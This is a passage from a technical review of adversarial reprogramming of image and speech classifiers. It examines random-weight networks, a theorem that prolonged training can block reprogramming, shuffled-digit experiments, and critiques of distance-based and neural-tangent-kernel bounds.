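The last two columns come from the same experiments, so the difference between them shows the effect of blending. Blending adds 3 points for EfficientNet, 12 to 13 for Inception V3, ResNet V2 50 and ResNet V2 101, 24 for ResNet-50 and 38 for ResNet V2 152. Choosing the best frame size for each network doesn't close the gap, since the best frames reach only 38.2% on ResNet V2 152 and 74.5% on ResNet-50. Cai and colleagues had also found that trained networks often do better with a program laid over an enlarged image.

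The effect of normalisation is less clear. With frames of similar proportions, ResNet V2 101 scores about 61 points higher than in 2018, Inception V3 about 32 and ResNet V2 152 about 23. EfficientNet reached 88.9% with its best frame, whereas Zheng and colleagues got 11.8% from a random EfficientNet, the same as without a program. Gains this large make normalisation a likely cause. However, Englert and Lazić report no run with the default normalisation record, and the studies may also differ in how they drew the random weights and ran the searches. ResNet V2 50 scored 16 points lower than in 2018, so either something besides the normalisation record matters or setting it this way can do harm.

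The noise images should also help because each program starts as random noise with the same distribution as the images that filled the record. When v is small, the combined image is nearly all program, so early in the search the signals in every layer should have close to mean 0 and variance 1. Many units then sit near their thresholds, where a small change in the program can switch them. This is an inference, but it fits the drop in accuracy when the image takes up more of the input. With a frame, Inception V3's accuracy falls from 77.3% at r ≈ 0.1 to 9.0% at r ≈ 0.46 and 3.3% at r ≈ 0.68. The last figure is worse than guessing among ten digits, which is possible only because most of the network's 1,000 labels stand for no digit.

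Accuracy is also low when v is very small. At v ≈ 0.001, every network scores between 10% and 13%, presumably because the digit is too faint to affect the output. The best value of v depends on the network. EfficientNet works best with much stronger digits than the others, reaching 95.1% at v ≈ 0.46.

Some of the averages combine successful and failed trials. At r ≈ 0.46, the framed EfficientNet averages 51.5% with a standard deviation of 45 points, because the search found a good program in some of the five trials and nothing useful in the others. The failures might come from the search or from an unlucky draw of weights. Each trial had its own weights, so the published averages can't be used to distinguish these explanations. Running several searches on one fixed set of random weights could distinguish them.

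These experiments also leave part of the 2018 puzzle unsolved. Changing the normalisation record changes the function a network computes, so finding a good program for the adjusted network doesn't prove that the search missed one for the unadjusted network. The results do show that random weights don't prevent these architectures from sorting digits.

### Digits, clothes and Japanese characters

Englert and Lazić ran the same experiments on two data sets that share MNIST's format but are harder. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing in ten categories, and Kuzushiji-MNIST contains ten classes of handwritten Japanese characters. The table gives accuracy in per cent for random networks with the normalisation set and v ≈ 0.046.

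| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Kuzushiji-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 91.8 | 77.0 | 75.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 91.1 | 76.2 | 63.4 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 90.9 | 76.3 | 62.1 |
| Inception V3 | 90.2 | 74.1 | 61.5 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 88.8 | 77.2 | 60.0 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 72.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 |

Accuracy is 2 to 16 percentage points lower on clothing than on digits. On Japanese characters it is at least about 28 points lower than on digits for every network except EfficientNet, where it is 16 points lower. EfficientNet does better with a different v, peaking at 82.2% on clothing and 81.4% on the characters.

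A linear classifier trained on the pixels of MNIST typically gets about 92% accuracy, so most of the reprogrammed random networks do about as well as a linear classifier. Only EfficientNet, at 95.1%, does clearly better. The theorem also requires its two-layer network only to match a linear classifier. An attacker who wanted a digit classifier would gain little from a random network, but the experiment was meant to test whether training is necessary.

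### Random weights with trained biases

A program acts like a set of first-layer biases, so a natural comparison is a random network whose biases are trained directly. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) freeze all the random weights, including the output weights, and train only the hidden units' biases. They prove that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs, a wide enough layer of random ReLU units can approximate the function to within any chosen error, with any chosen probability below 1.

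The proof starts from an ordinary small network that approximates the function. For each unit in that network, a vast number of random units will by chance include some with almost the same weights. Suitable biases keep those units working and switch off the rest. A random unit is very unlikely to match a given unit in all its weights, so the proof requires an enormous width, which Williams and colleagues say is orders of magnitude more than their experiments needed.

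One experiment used a single random layer of 32,000 units for seven tasks, each with ten classes of 28 × 28 images, and trained a separate set of biases for each task. The network did about as well as a fully trained network of the same size on most tasks and was significantly worse only on the Japanese characters. It had 32,000 trained values per task, compared with about 25 million in the fully trained network.

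A second experiment tested how much of this comes from switching units off. On 10,000 random units, trained biases reached 93.4% accuracy on MNIST. Trained masks, which can only keep a unit unchanged or remove it, reached 91.9% and kept about 4,500 units. Selecting units therefore accounts for nearly all the accuracy on this task, which fits how a program works in Englert and Lazić's theorem.

But training the biases gives far more control than adding a program to the input. In the experiment with seven tasks, a program p would have only 784 values, one for each pixel. A unit with input weights w_j would get the bias w_j·p, so all 32,000 biases would depend on those 784 values, and almost every combination of biases would be impossible to produce. The proof relies on networks far wider than their inputs, where this restriction is most severe, so it doesn't show that a program can make a random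 network compute any function. Setting each bias separately also requires access to the inside of the network, which an attacker who controls only the input lacks.

Williams and colleagues also provide independent evidence that the scale of random weights matters. They trained the biases of recurrent networks to generate an oscillating signal and varied the overall size of the frozen random connections. The networks succeeded when the size was at least 1 on their scale and failed below that. At 0.9, a network reproduced the first peak, and then its output went flat. The starting size didn't matter for fully trained networks with the same number of trained values, since training could correct it.

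### Random transformers

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) use more trained parts with a random network. They freeze a transformer's inner layers at their random values and train the vectors that represent each input token and position, together with the output layer that turns the final vector into a prediction. With two layers and vectors of 1,024 values, these networks solved four small algorithmic tasks perfectly. The table gives the median test accuracy over ten sets of random weights. The last three columns are for networks in which they trained only one end or used much shorter vectors.

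| Task | Input and output trained | Only input trained | Only output trained | Both trained, 16-value vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers modulo 199 | 100% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Finding the value that followed a given marker | 100% | 100% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 100% | 27.3% | 26.6% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 100% | 100% | 92.3% | 87.3% |

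Training the output alone is like fitting an output mapping without a program, and it never came close to perfect accuracy. Training the input alone solved three of the four tasks, so an untrained transformer can do the computation for those tasks if its input is in the right form. Network size also matters. Random networks with 16-value vectors failed or did poorly on every task, though a fully trained network of that size got 97.2% on modular addition and 100% on parentheses.

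This goes well beyond reprogramming, because a program is the same for every input, whereas here each token gets its own vector. For modular addition, the token vectors and the output layer contain more than 400,000 trained values for only 39,601 possible sums. The trained vectors arrange the numbers in a circle, as they do in fully trained networks, so part of the solution is in the encoding. A prefix gives less freedom, and in the GPT-2 experiment of *Probing via Prompting*, trained prefixes on random weights barely beat always guessing the most common label, although the tasks were also different.

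The random transformers did much worse when a task required storing many arbitrary facts. Zhong and Andreas tested this with a table that assigned a random number to each of 262,144 pairs of numbers. A fully trained network with 128-value vectors memorised 80.5% of the table, while the random one memorised 4.5%. Part of the gap comes from the random network having fewer trained values, but it also stored less in each, 0.41 bits compared with 2.88.

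The best random network had a loss of 2.64 per token on a collection of simple children's stories, compared with 1.35 for a fully trained network. The random network's sentences were mostly grammatical but made little sense. With about 10 million trained values, it did only as well as a fully trained network with 0.7 million. Two-layer random networks had lower losses than four-layer ones.

Zhong and Andreas attribute the pattern to the number of dimensions a task needs at once. Training the input steers the computation into a small part of the network's activation space, where the random layers happen to do something useful. To test this, they trained random networks with 512-value vectors to imitate smaller random transformers. The error rose sharply as the target's vectors grew from 12 to 16 to 32 values. Random networks can therefore often perform computations that need only a few dimensions,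 but at this size, computations that need a few dozen already cause trouble.

### Harder tasks

A network does not need learned features to be reprogrammed to classify handwritten digits. Random networks have also handled pictures of clothing, tweets and some arithmetic, with varying amounts of help from the trained input. Each of these tasks either has a compact exact rule or can be done reasonably well by much simpler classifiers.

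Few experiments have tested whether random networks can be reprogrammed for harder tasks. Elsayed and colleagues tested their random networks only on MNIST, not on counting squares or CIFAR-10, and Zheng and colleagues tested theirs only on two sets of digits. Englert and Lazić suggest harder tasks and transformer-based image classifiers as future work. Learned features probably matter more as tasks get harder, given the drop on Japanese characters and the weak results on stories. But those experiments differ too much from one another to show how hard a task must be before this happens.

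CIFAR-10 would be a good test for random networks, because programs on trained networks reach 59% to 69% accuracy there. A random network would need the same output mapping, sensible stored normalisation statistics and a choice between framing and blending. The difference in accuracy between the trained and random networks would measure how much of the trained networks' score depends on what they learned from ImageNet.

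## When training makes a network impossible to reprogram

Training can make a network harder to reprogram than it was with random weights. Englert and Lazić prove that if a two-layer ReLU network trains for an unlimited time on suitable data, there are many new tasks on which no program does much better than guessing. They also prove that good programs exist for the same network design and kind of task when the weights are random.

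### The data and the training procedure

The original task has two classes, +1 and −1, and the training set must be orthogonally separable. This means two examples have a positive dot product exactly when they share a class. Any single example could then classify the others by whether its dot product with them is positive. For example, the training set could have (2, 0) and (1, 1) in class +1 and (−1, 0) and (−1, −1) in class −1.

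Raw images rarely meet this assumption. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two images have a dot product of zero only when no pixel is above 0 in both. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025), which also relies on the assumption, calls it strong but reports that simple real data approximately meet it.

The network is trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The loss is either the logistic loss, the usual loss for two-class classifiers, or the exponential loss e^(−m), where m is the network's output multiplied by the correct class label. The starting weights need only satisfy mild conditions, such as each unit's output weight being as large as the length of its input weight vector. An earlier proof by Phuong and Lampert (2021) also required very small starting weights, but Englert and Lazić show that this is unnecessary.

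### How the units collapse to two directions

An example affects a unit's input weights only if it switches the unit on. Among the examples that do, gradient flow pulls a unit with a positive output weight towards those in class +1 and pushes it away from those in class −1. On orthogonally separable data, each of these forces either raises the unit's response to every class +1 example or leaves it unchanged, so they never conflict. Units with negative output weights behave the same way with the classes swapped. Eventually the network labels every training example correctly.

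Training continues after that, because neither loss ever reaches zero. The weights keep growing, and the examples with the smallest m contribute most of the remaining loss. The weights therefore turn towards directions that make the smallest m as large as possible for the weights' size.

In the limit, each unit with a positive output weight points along the maximum-margin vector v₁, the shortest vector whose dot product with every class +1 example is at least 1. Each unit with a negative output weight points along v₋₁, the maximum-margin vector for class −1. The remaining units have negligible weights by comparison. For the four examples above, v₁ is (0.5, 0.5) and v₋₁ is (−1, 0).

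However many units the network has, its output in the limit is

N(x) = ReLU(v₁·x) − ReLU(v₋₁·x)

apart from a positive factor that doesn't affect the sign. On the four examples this gives 1, 1, −1 and −1.

### Two biases instead of a thousand

Adding a program p turns the output into

N(x + p) = ReLU(v₁·x + b₁) − ReLU(v₋₁·x + b₋₁)

with b₁ = v₁·p and b₋₁ = v₋₁·p. In a random network with 1,000 units and enough inputs, an attacker can set 1,000 biases separately, but here there are only two.

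Suppose the new task is to give (−1, 1) a positive output and (1, −1) a negative one. The outputs for these inputs are ReLU(b₁) − ReLU(b₋₁ + 1) and ReLU(b₁) − ReLU(b₋₁ − 1). The output for (−1, 1) can never be higher than the output for (1, −1), so no choice of the two biases gets both right. The best the attacker can do is give both outputs the same sign, which scores 50%.

The general proof works the same way. If b₁ is no larger than b₋₁, the output is positive only when v₁·x is larger than v₋₁·x. When the new task's pattern φ points away from v₁ − v₋₁, few images of class +1 meet that condition, so the network gets nearly all of them wrong. If b₁ is larger, the network fails on class −1 instead, so the program only determines which class the network gets wrong.

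For noisy copies of φ and −φ, Englert and Lazić prove in their Proposition 4 that the accuracy of any program is at most

½ + ½ exp(−2dτ² cos² α)

where d is the number of input values and τ measures how easy the task is. The angle α lies between φ and v₁ − v₋₁, and the bound applies when α is more than 90°, which puts φ on the wrong side. A similar bound holds for the overlapping clouds of points.

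### How much the bound rules out

The table uses d = 150,528, the number of values in a 224 × 224 colour image, and an angle of 120°, for which cos² α is 0.25. The last column shows the accuracy of an ideal classifier that is given φ and checks whether the image is closer to φ or −φ.

| τ | Share of pixels flipped by noise | Upper bound for any program | Ideal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49% | 50.03% | 100% |
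| 0.005 | 49.5% | 57.6% | 99.99% |
| 0.002 | 49.8% | 87.0% | 94.0% |
| 0.001 | 49.9% | 96.4% | 78.1% |

The bound is strictest on easy tasks. When τ is large, nearly every image of a class leans the same way, so the network's fixed directions put nearly the whole class on the wrong side. In a harder task, noise moves many images to the right side by chance, so the bound is looser. At τ = 0.001, the bound on accuracy is 96.4%, which is more than any classifier could achieve. It is this loose partly because the exponential formula overestimates how many images noise moves across. A normal approximation at the same step of the proof gives a bound of about 67%.

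An angle of 120° is also unusual for unrelated tasks, because two unrelated directions in 150,528 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/388. With that cosine and τ = 0.01, the bound is 99.99%.

For such tasks, the formula for N(x + p) gives a better answer because it shows that the output depends on the image only through v₁·x and v₋₁·x. If φ is nearly perpendicular to both vectors, those two numbers contain almost no information about the class. With τ = 0.01, even an ideal classifier that uses only those two numbers would typically be right only about 51% of the time, while an ideal classifier that sees the whole image makes almost no mistakes. This limit holds for any program and any output mapping. It follows from the formula but isn't part of Proposition 4.

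### Choosing the output mapping afterwards

The failure at 120° is much easier to avoid. In the small example, the program (0, 1) gives (−1, 1) an output of −0.5 and (1, −1) an output of +0.5, so an attacker who reads a negative output as class +1 and a positive output as class −1 classifies both inputs correctly.

Englert and Lazić point out that choosing a different label mapping in advance does not fix the failure. With two classes there are only two one-to-one mappings, and each fails for a different half of all task directions. An attacker who looks at some examples before choosing can therefore swap the labels when the task requires it. With the values in the table's first row, swapping raises the achievable accuracy from at most 50.03% to at least 99.9%. A program large enough to keep both kinds of unit on for every image makes the network a linear classifier with weights v₁ − v₋₁,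 which suits that task once the labels are swapped. The frequency-based mapping of Tsai and colleagues chooses labels from the data in a similar way.

Ye and colleagues prove an identity that separates the two kinds of failure. Reprogramming's unavoidable error is the gap between the best allowed program and mapping and the best possible classifier. For the best choice of program, this gap equals the information about the new classes that is lost in the network's output plus the loss from restricting the mapping. In the small example, the whole gap comes from the fixed mapping. In a task whose direction is nearly perpendicular to v₁ and v₋₁, nearly all of it is lost information, which no change of labels can restore.

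### Finite training

Proposition 4 describes the limit of infinite training, and real training may stay far from it. With the exponential loss, reducing the loss on an example from 0.001 to 0.000001 means raising m from 6.9 to 13.8. The output grows with the square of the weights' size, so the weights need to grow by a factor of only about 1.4. Whatever remains of the random starting weights shrinks relative to the rest by the same factor.

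As long as some of that randomness remains, the units still differ slightly. If there are no more units than input values, an attacker can in general still set each bias separately, though the program must be larger as the differences shrink. Englert and Lazić suggest that longer training could defend against reprogramming, but they leave testing this to future work.

Chung, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Reprogramming Demystified* that, on the contrary, a network that does better on its original task should also be easier to reprogram. They assume networks so wide that training barely changes each unit, and show that the same property of the network's response to its original training data limits its error on both tasks. Units that barely change cannot collapse to two directions, so the two theories don't contradict each other. Chung and colleagues' experiments provide little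 evidence about frames, because accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs with a trained frame was between about 7% and 16%, and guessing gives 10%.

### A digit classifier that cannot learn other digits

In the best-known practical failure, networks trained to read handwritten Chinese digits reached no more than about 22% accuracy when reprogrammed to read Arabic ones, which surprised Zheng and colleagues. They argue that reprogramming works best when the new task is simple and the network has learned a complex function. They expect it to fail if the network is small, or if it is large but learned from a small and simple data set. In the second case, they suggest, the layers come to represent the images in nearly the same way and some layers no longer affect the prediction, so the network computes a simple function despite its size.

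On similar layers, Zheng and colleagues cite *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), which found that long runs of layers with similar representations appear as networks become deeper or wider. The same pattern appeared in narrower networks when the researchers kept the design fixed and reduced the training data, so it depends on the network's size relative to its data set. The paper did not study reprogramming, and Zheng and colleagues did not measure how similar the layers were in the networks that failed.

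Zheng and colleagues use the similar layers to explain the result for AlexNet, their large network, and attribute CWNet's failure to its small size. But CWNet has seven layers with weights, only one fewer than AlexNet. They ran it on 224 × 224 images, so its first fully connected layer alone needs about 36 million weights. That is a lot for a training set of 7,000 Chinese digits, so the similar layers may explain CWNet's failure too.

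In both accounts, simple training data leaves the network with few ways to respond to a new image, exactly two in Englert and Lazić's limit. But that limit describes training that continues indefinitely, and Zheng and colleagues trained their digit networks for only ten passes through the data. That is about 70,000 images for the Chinese digits and about 600,000 for MNIST, counting repeats. The MNIST networks were about twice as accurate after reprogramming. The ImageNet networks, which reprogrammed best, see 1.2 million images in a single pass. The training data also differed, so these comparisons can't show that longer training helps, but they give no sign that it hurts.

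The MNIST-trained networks also differ from the limit in how they respond to frames over blank pixels. The maximum-margin vectors are weighted sums of training examples, so they are zero at any pixel that is zero in every example. Zheng and colleagues padded their MNIST images with zeros outside the central 28 × 28 pixels. In the limit, a frame entirely in the padded area would therefore set both biases to zero and have no effect. In the experiment, frames in that area raised accuracy on Chinese digits by about 36 points. The theorem does not cover these networks, because they are convolutional and apply the same filters everywhere, but they were clearly not close to the state it describes.

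Digit classifiers can sometimes be reused for other tasks. Ye and colleagues took two networks that read upright MNIST digits and reported only the predicted digit, and used them to decide whether a digit turned by 90° was odd or even. When they left the image unchanged and freely chose which predicted digits stood for "odd", the error was 35% to 40%, even with 3,200 training examples. When they could also choose one of four rotations to apply to every image, the error fell to 1.0% and 0.6%, and 50 examples were enough. Choosing the rotation but allowing only a threshold rule for the mapping left the error at 34% to 36%. A rotation rearranges the pixels, which a fixed pattern can't do, so this form of reprogramming is more flexible than the one that failed for Zheng and colleagues. Still, the result shows that a network trained only on digits can keep the information that a related task needs.

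### Whether anyone has tested long training

There seems to be no published experiment from 2023 to 2026 that measures how well programs work as a network is trained for longer. The closest work is on neural collapse, in which the features that a network computes just before its final layer shrink towards a single point for each class. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* proves that this collapse occurs in two-layer networks under conditions much like Englert and Lazić's. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) argues that it may not occur in standard training, so ordinary classifiers may not approach this limit.

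*Can We Understand Plasticity Through Neural Collapse?* (2024) examines whether collapse makes a network harder to train further. During the first 100 passes of preliminary training on a ResNet-18, collapse correlated with the accuracy the network later reached on the full data set. After that, collapse kept increasing while accuracy stayed roughly level. The second stage of training changed the weights, though, and a program has to work without changing them.

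*Generalizing to Out-of-Sample Degradations via Model Reprogramming* (2024) is closer to the question, because it compares trained and untrained networks with the weights frozen. It reprogrammed image-repair networks to handle kinds of damage they had not trained on. Untrained networks gave better results than networks trained on one kind of damage, so training made reprogramming harder in this case. However, the experiment compared only some training with none, and it used learned transformation modules instead of a single fixed pattern.

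## Pretraining, model size and the distance between tasks

Training a network on a small, simple data set can leave it hard to reprogram, but training on ImageNet usually helps. Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed six networks to read digits, and five did far worse with random weights than with ImageNet weights. Pretraining (training on the original task) therefore gave these networks something that the programs could use. If that was information about what things look like, programs should work best when the new task resembles the original one. If it was something less specific, such as signals of a sensible size and units that respond differently to different images, resemblance should matter much less.

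### Digits with shuffled pixels

Elsayed and colleagues tested how much resemblance between the two tasks' images matters by shuffling the pixels of the MNIST digits. The shuffle has to be the same for every digit, because a different one each time would destroy nearly all the information about which digit it was. Shuffling turns strokes and loops into scattered specks that look like neither digits nor ImageNet photographs. They then searched for a program for each network.

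The table gives each network's accuracy on shuffled digits and the difference from its accuracy on ordinary digits. It also gives each network's accuracy on ImageNet, the original task, and on CIFAR-10 after reprogramming.

| Frozen network | ImageNet | Shuffled digits | Difference from ordinary digits (points) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 78.0% | 97.09% | −0.44 | 69.11% |
| Inception V4 | 80.2% | 97.15% | +0.69 | 66.83% |
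| Inception-ResNet V2 | 80.4% | 96.83% | −0.61 | 67.19% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 77.8% | 96.91% | +1.57 | 62.10% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 77.0% | 96.78% | +0.14 | 63.01% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 75.6% | 97.17% | +2.21 | 58.58% |

The reprogrammed networks classified shuffled digits about as accurately as ordinary ones, and four of the six did slightly better on the shuffled ones. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that knowledge transferred between similar kinds of data does not explain why reprogramming works.

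That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't make the learned weights useless. A convolutional filter multiplies a small patch of pixels by its weights and adds up the results, whatever the patch shows. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way gives each digit its own typical arrangement of specks, so the filters can still produce different outputs for different digits. Testing random networks on shuffled digits would show whether learned filters do this better than random ones, but Elsayed and colleagues tested their random networks only on ordinary digits.

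The six accuracies on shuffled digits are all within 0.4 points of one another, about the spread expected by chance with 10,000 test digits. On this task, neither the attacker's choice of network nor the network's ImageNet accuracy made a measurable difference.

### Photographs are harder, and the choice of network matters more

On CIFAR-10 the same six networks differ by more than ten points, and those with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to do better (the correlation is 0.76). With only six networks, this could be chance (p is about 0.08), and the three Inception networks differ from the three ResNets in design as well as in ImageNet accuracy. But we would expect this pattern if programs for photographs depend on what the network learned, and it does not appear with shuffled digits.

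How well a program works doesn't depend only on how closely the new images resemble the training images. CIFAR-10 photographs look much more like ImageNet photographs than scattered specks do, yet accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 28 to 39 points lower. Its images are also much harder to classify, which seems to outweigh any help from the similar subject matter.

It's also unclear how much visual knowledge the CIFAR-10 programs used. Their accuracy is close to that of a typical fully connected network, which has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours and would do equally well on shuffled photographs. The frozen networks probably contained far more useful information than the programs extracted, since a linear probe on a smaller ImageNet network, ResNet-18, gets 86%. Elsayed and colleagues shuffled only the digits, so a useful test would be to shuffle the CIFAR-10 photographs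 too. If accuracy fell sharply, the programs must have been using learned features that depend on the arrangement of pixels.

### Speech networks and time series

A new task can be further from the original one than digits are from photographs. In *Voice2Series*, Yang, Tsai and Chen (2021) took networks trained to recognise spoken words and reprogrammed them to classify time series, such as heart recordings, electricity demand and the movements of worms. The networks had learned 35 words from a collection of 105,829 recordings and recognised the word in about 96.9% of test recordings.

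These networks take an input of about 16,000 values, or one second of sound, while the time series have between 24 and 2,709 values. The program fills the positions that the series leaves empty. Yang and colleagues also repeat the series up to ten times along the input. Their output mapping randomly assigns several words to each class, such as 17 words each when there are two classes.

Over 30 data sets, the better of the two reprogrammed networks averaged 89.4%, compared with 88.0% for the best published result on each data set by any method. The reprogrammed network scored higher on 13 data sets, the same on six and lower on 11.

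Fine-tuning the same network averaged only 57.6%, but this baseline is suspiciously weak. It scored 9.5% on a data set with seven classes and 19.0% on one with four, both worse than guessing. Results this low look more like training that went wrong than overfitting from limited data, which Yang and colleagues suggest as the cause.

Three of the reprogrammed network's wins are also hard to interpret. On FordA, FordB and Lightning2, the fine-tuned network and both reprogrammed networks scored exactly 100%, while the best earlier results were 96.4%, 92.9% and 86.9%. The way the data was prepared may have made these tasks too easy. These three tasks account for more than half of the average advantage over the published results.

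Even excluding those three data sets, the experiment shows that a network trained only on spoken words can classify many unrelated signals with a fixed pattern and a random mapping.

### A bound based on distance

Yang and colleagues also put the distance between tasks into a formula. They define the risk as the average length of the difference between the network's list of probabilities and the correct answer, written as a list with 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. The risk is 0 if every answer is right and fully confident, and √2, about 1.41, if every answer is wrong and fully confident. Their theorem is

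R_new ≤ R_original + 2√K · W₁

K is the number of original labels, and W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between two clouds of points. The points are the network's scores before it turns them into probabilities, with one cloud for its original data and the other for the new data with the program in place. For clouds of equal size, W₁ is the smallest average distance between paired points that any one-to-one pairing of the two clouds can give.

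By this formula, reprogramming should work well if the original network is accurate and the program gives the new data scores like those of the original data. If the two distributions of scores are identical, W₁ is 0 and the network should do as well on the new task as on the original one.

In practice, the bound is too loose to rule anything out. With 35 words, 2√K is about 11.8, and Yang and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.83. The bound on the risk is therefore more than 21, but the risk can't exceed 1.41. The distance would have to fall below about 0.12 for the bound to exclude any result.

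Yang and colleagues' measurements probably understate the distance, too. To save computation, they projected the clouds onto 1,000 random lines and combined the distances along those lines. If two clouds in 35 dimensions differ only by a shift, this method gives about a sixth of the full distance.

A more basic problem is that W₁ ignores the labels. Suppose a speech network recognises "yes" and "no" perfectly, and the mapping assigns "yes" to healthy heartbeats and "no" to abnormal ones. If the best available program gives healthy heartbeats the scores of "no" and abnormal ones the scores of "yes", the two clouds coincide and W₁ is 0. The theorem then implies almost perfect accuracy, even though every answer is wrong.

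This case contradicts the theorem, and the error seems to come from a lemma in Yang and colleagues' proof. The lemma says that if one input is drawn at random from each data set, the average difference between the network's outputs is at most 2√K · W₁. If both data sets are the same collection of spoken words, W₁ is 0, but two random recordings often contain different words and get different outputs, so the average difference is not 0. The lemma fails because it pairs points at random, while W₁ uses the best possible pairing.

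The distance could still be a useful indicator without a valid theorem. Yang and colleagues found that the distance and the test loss followed a similar trend during the search on one data set. Of their two speech networks, the one with the smaller average distance (1.829 against 1.873) and the lower loss on spoken words also had the higher average accuracy after reprogramming (89.4% against 87.4%). But a comparison of only two networks would agree with the theory half the time by chance.

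The shared trend may also have a simpler explanation. A trained speech network is usually confident about one word when given real speech, and the search for a program pushes the network towards confident answers on the new data. This alone could make the two clouds more alike. W₁ also depends on the finished program, so an attacker can't use it to choose a network before searching. The same limitation is the main objection to Zheng and colleagues' final alignment measure.

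### The kernel account

Chung and colleagues try to explain why networks that do well on their original task also seem easier to reprogram. They cite this pattern from earlier work, including AutoVP, a benchmark of programs for images. Their explanation uses the neural tangent kernel, which for a network f with trainable values θ is

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where both gradients are with respect to θ. As *Neural Tangent Kernel for Explaining NNs* explains, the idea is to ask how the output for one input changes after a tiny training step on another. If k is large, learning from x′ also changes the answer for x. If k is 0, it doesn't.

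For infinitely wide networks the kernel stays constant during training, and a formula gives the trained network's answers directly. The formula needs the kernel value for every pair of training examples, arranged in a matrix. Suppose there are two examples, and each has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.9 with the other:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Example 2 | 0.9 | 1 |

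The eigenvalues of this matrix measure how easily training can produce different patterns of answers. The eigenvalue is 1.9 for giving both examples the same answer and 0.1 for giving them opposite answers. Training leaves a share σ/(σ + λ) of the error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ, where σ is a constant that prevents extreme fits. With σ = 0.1, 5% of the error remains if the two examples should have the same answer, but 50% remains if they should have opposite answers. The examples are hard to tell apart because they are nearly the same under the kernel.

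The smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, belongs to the pattern that is hardest to produce. Chung and colleagues prove that the average squared error on the training examples is at most

σ/(σ + λ_min)

when the correct answers are lists with a single 1. A large λ_min therefore guarantees a low training error. Accuracy on new examples is a separate matter, which they argue changes little when the kernel changes slightly.

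In a reprogrammed model, only the input layer and the output mapping have trainable values. A dot product over both groups of values is the sum of the dot products over each group, so the kernel splits into two parts:

k = k_input + k_output

For a program added to the image, k_input compares how the outputs for two images change when the program changes. For a linear output mapping, k_output is the dot product of the frozen network's outputs for the two images. If the network gives two images nearly the same outputs, the mapping can hardly separate them.

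The argument about linear models also follows from the input part. In a linear model with one output, changing the program changes the output by the same amount for every image. All entries of the kernel matrix are therefore equal, so the only pattern with a nonzero eigenvalue is the one that changes all the answers equally.

To connect the new task to the original one, Chung and colleagues assume that a kernel formula also describes the frozen network. They add conditions under which the smallest eigenvalue for the new task grows with the smallest eigenvalue for the original task. A large smallest eigenvalue for the original task would then mean low error on both tasks, which would explain why better networks are easier to reprogram.

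### Problems with the theory

The theory assumes very wide networks, but the plain convolutional networks (CNNs) in Chung and colleagues' experiments have only 32 channels per layer. The theory also applies the kernel to networks that have already been trained, although the kernel began as a model of infinitely wide networks with suitable random weights. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) investigate whether it also describes the fine-tuning of pretrained language models.

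For a program that frames the image, the bound on the error is also empty. A kernel matrix can't have more nonzero eigenvalues than there are trainable values. Chung and colleagues place a 24 × 24 image inside a 32 × 32 input, so the frame has

32 × 32 × 3 − 24 × 24 × 3 = 1,344

values, and a linear mapping between ten old and ten new labels adds at most 100. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, each with ten outputs to fit, so nearly all of the 500,000 eigenvalues are 0. With λ_min = 0, the upper limit on the error is 1, which is the error of a model that outputs 0 for every label.

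The results that link the two tasks have the same problem. They show only that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, is at least 0, which is true of every kernel. The lower bound on the input part's smallest eigenvalue contains a factor that is 0 for any frame, because a frame leaves the centre of the image unchanged. The bound for the output part contains a factor that is 0 whenever the original training set has more images than labels.

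Even without these zeros, λ_min would be the wrong measure for most programs. A large λ_min means that the program and mapping can fit any labels, even random ones, but the program only needs to produce the pattern of labels in the new task. The MNIST frame for Inception V3 has 265,851 values, fewer than the 600,000 outputs it would have to fit (ten for each of 60,000 training digits). Its λ_min is therefore 0 too, yet it classifies 97.5% of the test digits correctly. Zheng and colleagues' gradient alignment at least depends on the new task's labels.

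One of the conditions linking the tasks also cannot be checked in practice. It requires the frozen network's features to respond strongly enough to changes in the new inputs, compared with the largest eigenvalue for the original task. Many different sets of features have the same kernel, so Chung and colleagues concede that the condition is "not practically identifiable". It also contains a constant that can be any positive number, so it restricts little unless that constant is similar across networks.

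### What the kernel experiments found

Chung and colleagues trained small plain CNNs, VGG networks and ResNets on the ten-class ImageNet-10 and reprogrammed them for CIFAR-10 and street-view digits. VGG networks pool the image between groups of convolutional layers. Besides the frame, they tried a fully connected input layer that computes every value of the 32 × 32 input from the whole 24 × 24 image. This layer has about 5.3 million trainable values and changes each image differently, so it is much more powerful than a program.

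One study found that the smallest eigenvalue on the original task rises with depth for VGG networks, ResNets and plain CNNs. The theory then predicts that the loss on both tasks falls with depth. The study reports that this happens in VGG networks and ResNets but not in plain CNNs.

Their CIFAR-10 figures for the fully connected input layer don't match this description. The table gives accuracy after reprogramming, with the loss in brackets. Depth is the number of convolutional layers in the plain CNN and the number of groups of layers in the others.

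| Frozen network | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 44.2% (1.75) | 46.8% (1.57) | 46.8% (1.55) |
| Plain CNN | 37.9% (2.00) | 42.9% (1.92) | 45.4% (1.77) |
| ResNet | 48.2% (1.49) | 47.2% (1.51) | 46.9% (1.54) |

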